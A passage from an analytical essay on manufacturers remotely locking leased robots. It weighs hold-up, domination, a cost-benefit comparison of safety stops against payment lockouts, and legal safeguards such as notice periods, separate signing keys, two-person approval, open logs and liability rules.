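Makers can also answer that the customer agreed to the terms, perhaps in return for a lower rent. This argument is stronger when the customer is a logistics company with lawyers than when it is a family. It does not apply to the workers near the robot, who signed nothing. LPE Project's *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, a short version of Crootof's argument, adds that contract law leaves the parties to decide for themselves what price to put on harm. Courts refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms, but they seldom consider a limit on liability for property damage to be one.

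Consent also counts for less once leaving has become expensive. In what economists call the hold-up problem, one side spends money that is useful only in a particular relationship, and the other side can then demand better terms because its partner can't easily leave.

Suppose a warehouse rents 20 robots and spends $400,000 moving its shelves, training its staff and connecting its stock software to the maker's system. None of this would work with another maker's robots. Before signing, the warehouse would have refused to pay $100,000 more than a competitor charged. At renewal it will probably pay the extra $100,000, because switching would cost $400,000.

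A lockout puts immediate pressure on a customer to pay, as happened when Logisticon disabled Revlon's warehouse software. A customer that loses $20,000 for each day without its robots would lose $60,000 in three days, more than a disputed bill of $50,000, and replacing the robots would take weeks.

Losing the robots' records can also make it harder for a customer to change suppliers. Innovation & Infrastructure Review counts site maps and remembered routes among the records that robots create as they work, and warns that a customer gives these up by default if the contract doesn't mention them. A customer that owned its maps might be able to pass them to a new supplier, though another maker's robots might not be able to read them.

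Hold-up can hurt the maker too. Agility needs about 21 months of rent to recover the cost of building a Digit. After six months, a customer could withhold the rent, keep the robots inside its locked building and demand a discount. A lockout protects the maker from this but makes the customer vulnerable instead.

Makers also lose business if customers fear a lockout, because a cautious warehouse operator will rent fewer robots and spend less on adapting the warehouse to them. A maker may therefore gain by accepting limits that it cannot later remove.

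### A power that the maker never uses

Some political philosophers would object to a maker having the power to lock a robot unfairly, even if it never did so. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that person ever does. A slave with a kind master may never receive a cruel order, but still has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls the master's power domination, and freedom from it non-domination.

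In a milder version of this example, a warehouse manager who knows that the maker can stop the robots may decide not to dispute a bill, publish a bad review or hire an independent repairer. Some companies have used such powers out of spite. Crootof describes how the owner of Garadget disabled a customer's internet-connected garage door opener because of a bad review on Amazon. In a North Carolina case that Elvy cites, a lender repeatedly rejected a driver's payments and then disabled the car because the driver had argued with the lender's wife.

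One objection is that this idea would count too many kinds of power as domination, since an electricity company can also cut off a warehouse and few people feel dominated by it. Pettit answers that power counts as domination only when its holder can use it without effective checks. Electricity companies usually have to follow rules on disconnection, and customers can complain to a regulator. On this view, a maker could keep the power to lock a robot if the customer could rely on similar rules.

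Buying a robot instead of renting it would not always have reduced the maker's control, though makers can rightly point out that customers chose to rent. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale for Spot give the company more explicit power to disable the robot than its lease does. Customers who want a capable robot without a remote connection may also have few options.

Reputation also restrains makers. A maker with a $300 million order for 1,000 robots will hesitate to lock any of them over a disputed invoice. Small customers have less influence, and reputation works only if other customers hear about the abuse. Crootof points out that confidentiality terms can keep them from learning how a dispute ended. Reputation restrains makers least when they are close to bankruptcy, because they then have the least to lose from a bad name and the greatest need for cash.

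Customers can misuse robots too. Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics described one response to NDTV, declining to renew the robot's licence, but this would come too late for somebody facing an armed robot. If makers could not stop a robot quickly, that person would depend entirely on the customer's good behaviour, which is another form of domination. This is a strong reason to keep a remote stop for dangerous situations, but it does not support locking customers out of their robots over debt.

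### What a fast stop costs and what it prevents

An invented example shows how different these two uses are. A maker has 1,000 robots at work when it discovers a defect that injures somebody once in every 10,000 robot-days, or once every ten days across the fleet. Engineers will have a repair ready at the end of day 20.

If the robots keep working until then, the expected number of injuries is 2. If the maker stops the whole fleet at the end of day 1, it is 0.1, an expected reduction of 1.9 injuries.

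It also leaves 1,000 robots idle for 19 days. If each idle robot costs its customer $500 a day, the lost work comes to $9.5 million, or $5 million for each injury avoided. That is far too much to prevent a sprained wrist, but reasonable if the injuries are likely to be fatal, since the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million.

Each row after the first changes one assumption:

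| Assumption | Injuries avoided | Lost work | Lost work per injury avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.9 | $9.5 million | $5 million |
| Without a remote stop, technicians would halt 50 robots a day by hand | 0.95 | $4.75 million | $5 million |
| The defect injures someone every 1,000 robot-days | 19 | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| A remote repair is ready two days after the stop | 1.9 | $1 million | About $0.5 million |
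| The maker removes the danger by restricting one function, at $50 a day | 1.9 | $0.95 million | $0.5 million |

The second row shows that a remote stop is worth less in total if the maker has another fairly quick way to halt its robots. The cost of avoiding each injury stays the same, because each one still requires 10,000 idle robot-days. That cost depends on how dangerous the defect is and how much an idle day costs. It is lower in the last two rows because the robots go back to work or keep working. Quick repairs and narrow restrictions are therefore usually better uses of remote control than a long shutdown.

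If the maker also locks robots for unpaid rent, and errors in its records cause it to lock 1% of the fleet wrongly each month, there will be 120 wrongful lockouts a year. If each lasts two days, customers lose 240 robot-days, worth $120,000. These lockouts prevent practically no injuries, because the maker chooses the robots for their payment records and not for any fault.

The benefit of payment lockouts is financial. At $8,500 a month for each robot, the maker bills $102 million a year for the fleet. If customers would otherwise leave 2% of this unpaid, and the threat of a lockout halves that, the maker collects about $1 million more a year. It could compensate every wrongly locked customer in full and keep almost nine-tenths of that extra $1 million.

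Most of the extra million is money that customers already owed the maker, so unlike an avoided injury, it is not a gain for everyone. The result also depends heavily on the error rate and the cost of a lost day. If wrongful lockouts always came in the busiest week of the year and cost ten times as much, customers would lose $1.2 million, more than the maker gained.

A maker that gave up payment lockouts would save its customers the $120,000 and could still prevent all 1.9 injuries. The safety benefits of remote control therefore cannot justify using it to collect debts, as long as the maker can keep remote safety controls without payment lockouts.

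### Separate controls for safety and payment

A maker could separate the two powers by giving its safety engineers and its billing staff different signing keys. Every robot would carry out commands signed with the safety key immediately. It would carry out commands signed with the billing key only once the customer's notice period had ended and the robot was on its dock, so a mistaken invoice could never stop a robot in the middle of a task.

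Crootof gives a legal reason for such a separation. Under her proposal, courts would judge a company by its purpose. If it changed its policy for its own benefit and the change caused harm, they would hold it to a higher standard of care and might presume it liable even without negligence. They could be more lenient if it was genuinely trying to protect users or the public, or to comply with new regulations. A maker with separate controls could more easily prove its purpose.

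The weakness is that the maker decides what counts as safety, so it could describe a payment lockout as a safety measure. Sometimes that would be justified, because a customer who stops paying may also stop receiving maintenance, and an unmaintained robot can become dangerous. Requiring the maker to name a specific fault for every safety stop would make false labels easier to challenge. But the maker also controls the software that distinguishes the keys, and could remove the separation in an update. Preventing that would require an outside body to inspect the updates or hold one of the keys.

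### Notice and time to pay

Connecticut already limits electronic lockouts of leased business equipment. The state's ordinary lease law, in the Connecticut General Statutes, sets conditions much like UCITA's original ones, including 15 days' notice, a ban on lockouts that would endanger the public, and a right to recover indirect losses from a wrongful lockout. The rules also cover locating leased goods electronically, so a lessor may have to give notice before tracking a robot to repossess it.

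These rules have gaps. In a consumer lease, the customer has to agree to the lockout term separately, but a business counts as having agreed if the clause is anywhere in the lease. A lease can also specify another state's law. Massachusetts law governs the Spot lease, so a factory in Hartford might not get Connecticut's protection. And 15 days is far too long if the customer broke the lease by mounting a gun on the robot, unless the maker can stop the robot under a separate safety power.

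New Jersey has a more detailed timetable for cars. According to Elvy, a lender must wait five days after a default if payments are weekly and ten days otherwise. It must then warn the driver 72 hours before the lockout and allow the driver at least 48 hours' use of the car. A similar 48 hours could let a warehouse that leases robots finish urgent orders or find temporary workers.

Elvy proposes stronger limits for consumers' cars. One is to ban lenders from disabling them at all, which she concedes is somewhat paternalistic. Her milder alternative is to treat a lockout as a repossession everywhere, as Nevada does. She also suggests that states allow only one continuous lockout after each default, with a legal maximum length. Legal Action Chicago, which represents poor and underserved clients, has suggested a maximum of 30 days. A lender would then have to collect the car or unlock it when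 the time ran out, and could no longer switch it off and on repeatedly or leave it disabled for more than two years, as one borrower alleged.

A time limit on lockouts would suit leased robots, because a maker that had locked one would soon have to take it back and rent it to somebody else. An outright ban on lockouts is harder to justify for businesses, which can usually bear one better than a driver who needs the car to get to work. Notice and time limits both give a dishonest customer time to hide the robot or sell its parts.

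### Waiting for a safe state

Elvy explains that in Colorado, a secured lender may not disable software embedded in business equipment if immediate injury to people or property is reasonably foreseeable. This rule would plausibly protect a worker standing under a robot's load, but it is part of the law on secured loans, so it may not cover a robot under a true lease.

A robot could apply the same principle automatically by locking only after it returns to its dock. A customer could not delay the lock indefinitely by keeping the robot busy, because it has to return to recharge.

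Locking a robot on its dock can endanger the people who rely on it. A hospital robot locked there may leave patients waiting for their medicine. For such customers, the maker would also have to check that somebody else could do the work. A safety stop also can't always wait until the robot reaches its dock, since even the short walk back may be dangerous.

### A second approver, open records and an outside reviewer

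Requiring two people to approve a lockout would apply a principle from computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that, where feasible, systems require two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or dishonest employee could compromise them. A second approver could stop a lockout like the one over the argument with the lender's wife.

Requiring a second employee's approval would be less effective against errors like USASF's if both employees relied on the same wrong record. The second employee should therefore check an independent source, for example by phoning the customer. Waiting for a second approval before a safety stop could lead to an injury. One employee could be allowed to stop the fleet immediately, with a second employee's approval required to keep it stopped for more than a day.

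Open logs would help a customer challenge a mistake after it happened. Customers could not use encrypted service logs like Spot's for this, because only Boston Dynamics can read them. A useful log would record every remote command, who sent it and why, and the customer would hold a copy that the maker could not alter.

Makers have reasons to refuse, since detailed logs can reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and robots' records are valuable for training new models. A log also can't show whether the reason an employee entered was true. The EU's Data Act gives customers some of this data, but not a complete record of the maker's commands.

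Under independent review, a customer could dispute the reason for a lockout during the notice period, and the lockout would then have to wait until an arbitrator or regulator had decided. Similarly, in British construction law, an adjudicator normally decides a payment dispute within 28 days, and the losing side must comply but can still go to court later. The rules could require the customer to pay the disputed rent to a neutral party in the meantime, to discourage objections made only to gain time.

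A review may cost more than one month's rent for a single robot, so small customers would need a cheap version. An arbitrator chosen and paid by the maker would have a reason to favour the maker. Safety stops could not wait for a review, so a reviewer could only decide afterwards whether the maker had been right to stop the robot.

### Paying for wrongful lockouts

Connecticut's rule on indirect losses matters because commercial leases can normally exclude liability for them. Under the Connecticut General Statutes' *Sec. 42a-2A-711. Contractual modification of remedy*, courts do not presume that such an exclusion is unfair when the loss is commercial. Without the special rule for electronic self-help, a warehouse that lost a major client because of a lockout might recover only a few days' rent.

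A customer still has to prove its losses, which can take years. A fixed payment for each hour of a lockout, like the one in India's phone rules, would be quicker. In the example of 1,000 robots, $500 a day would cover the average loss. If the payment were too low, makers would treat it as a small fee for careless lockouts. A maker might also hesitate to halt a dangerous robot if it had to pay for safety stops, so fixed payments should apply only to lockouts for debt. They are worth little if the maker is bankrupt, unless it has insured itself or set money aside.

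Crootof's proposal deals with a different kind of loss, physical harm caused by what she calls remote interference, which means altering or deactivating a device over a network. She argues that companies should have a duty, towards bystanders as well as users, to interfere only when it is reasonably safe. She describes three ways in which courts could bring this about:

- **An implied warranty.** The law would read a promise of reasonable interference into every contract.
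- **An "interference defect".** This would be a new kind of product defect, alongside faults in design, manufacturing and warnings. It would exist if remote interference made a device inherently dangerous, for example by switching off something that people relied on.
- **A fiduciary duty.** Companies that control especially risky devices, such as pacemakers, would owe their users loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do.

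Crootof also proposes that courts presume a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for foreseeable physical harm. If a payment lockout made a robot drop a box on a worker, the worker could sue the maker without having a contract with it, and the lease would not protect the maker.

The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Crootof acknowledges. An injured person may never learn that a remote command caused the accident. Many contracts send disputes to private arbitration, and a lawsuit over a minor injury can cost more than the compensation would be. Companies could also write a weaker warranty into their terms, and courts often prefer a written warranty to an implied one. Crootof wrote mainly about household devices, and the duty she proposes covers injuries and property damage. It would largely not cover the most common loss from a wrongful lockout, which is an idle warehouse.

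A maker could also face claims both for stopping a robot and for leaving it running. Crootof's more lenient standard for genuine safety measures would reduce that risk, but a maker might still hesitate to stop a robot on weak evidence of a defect.
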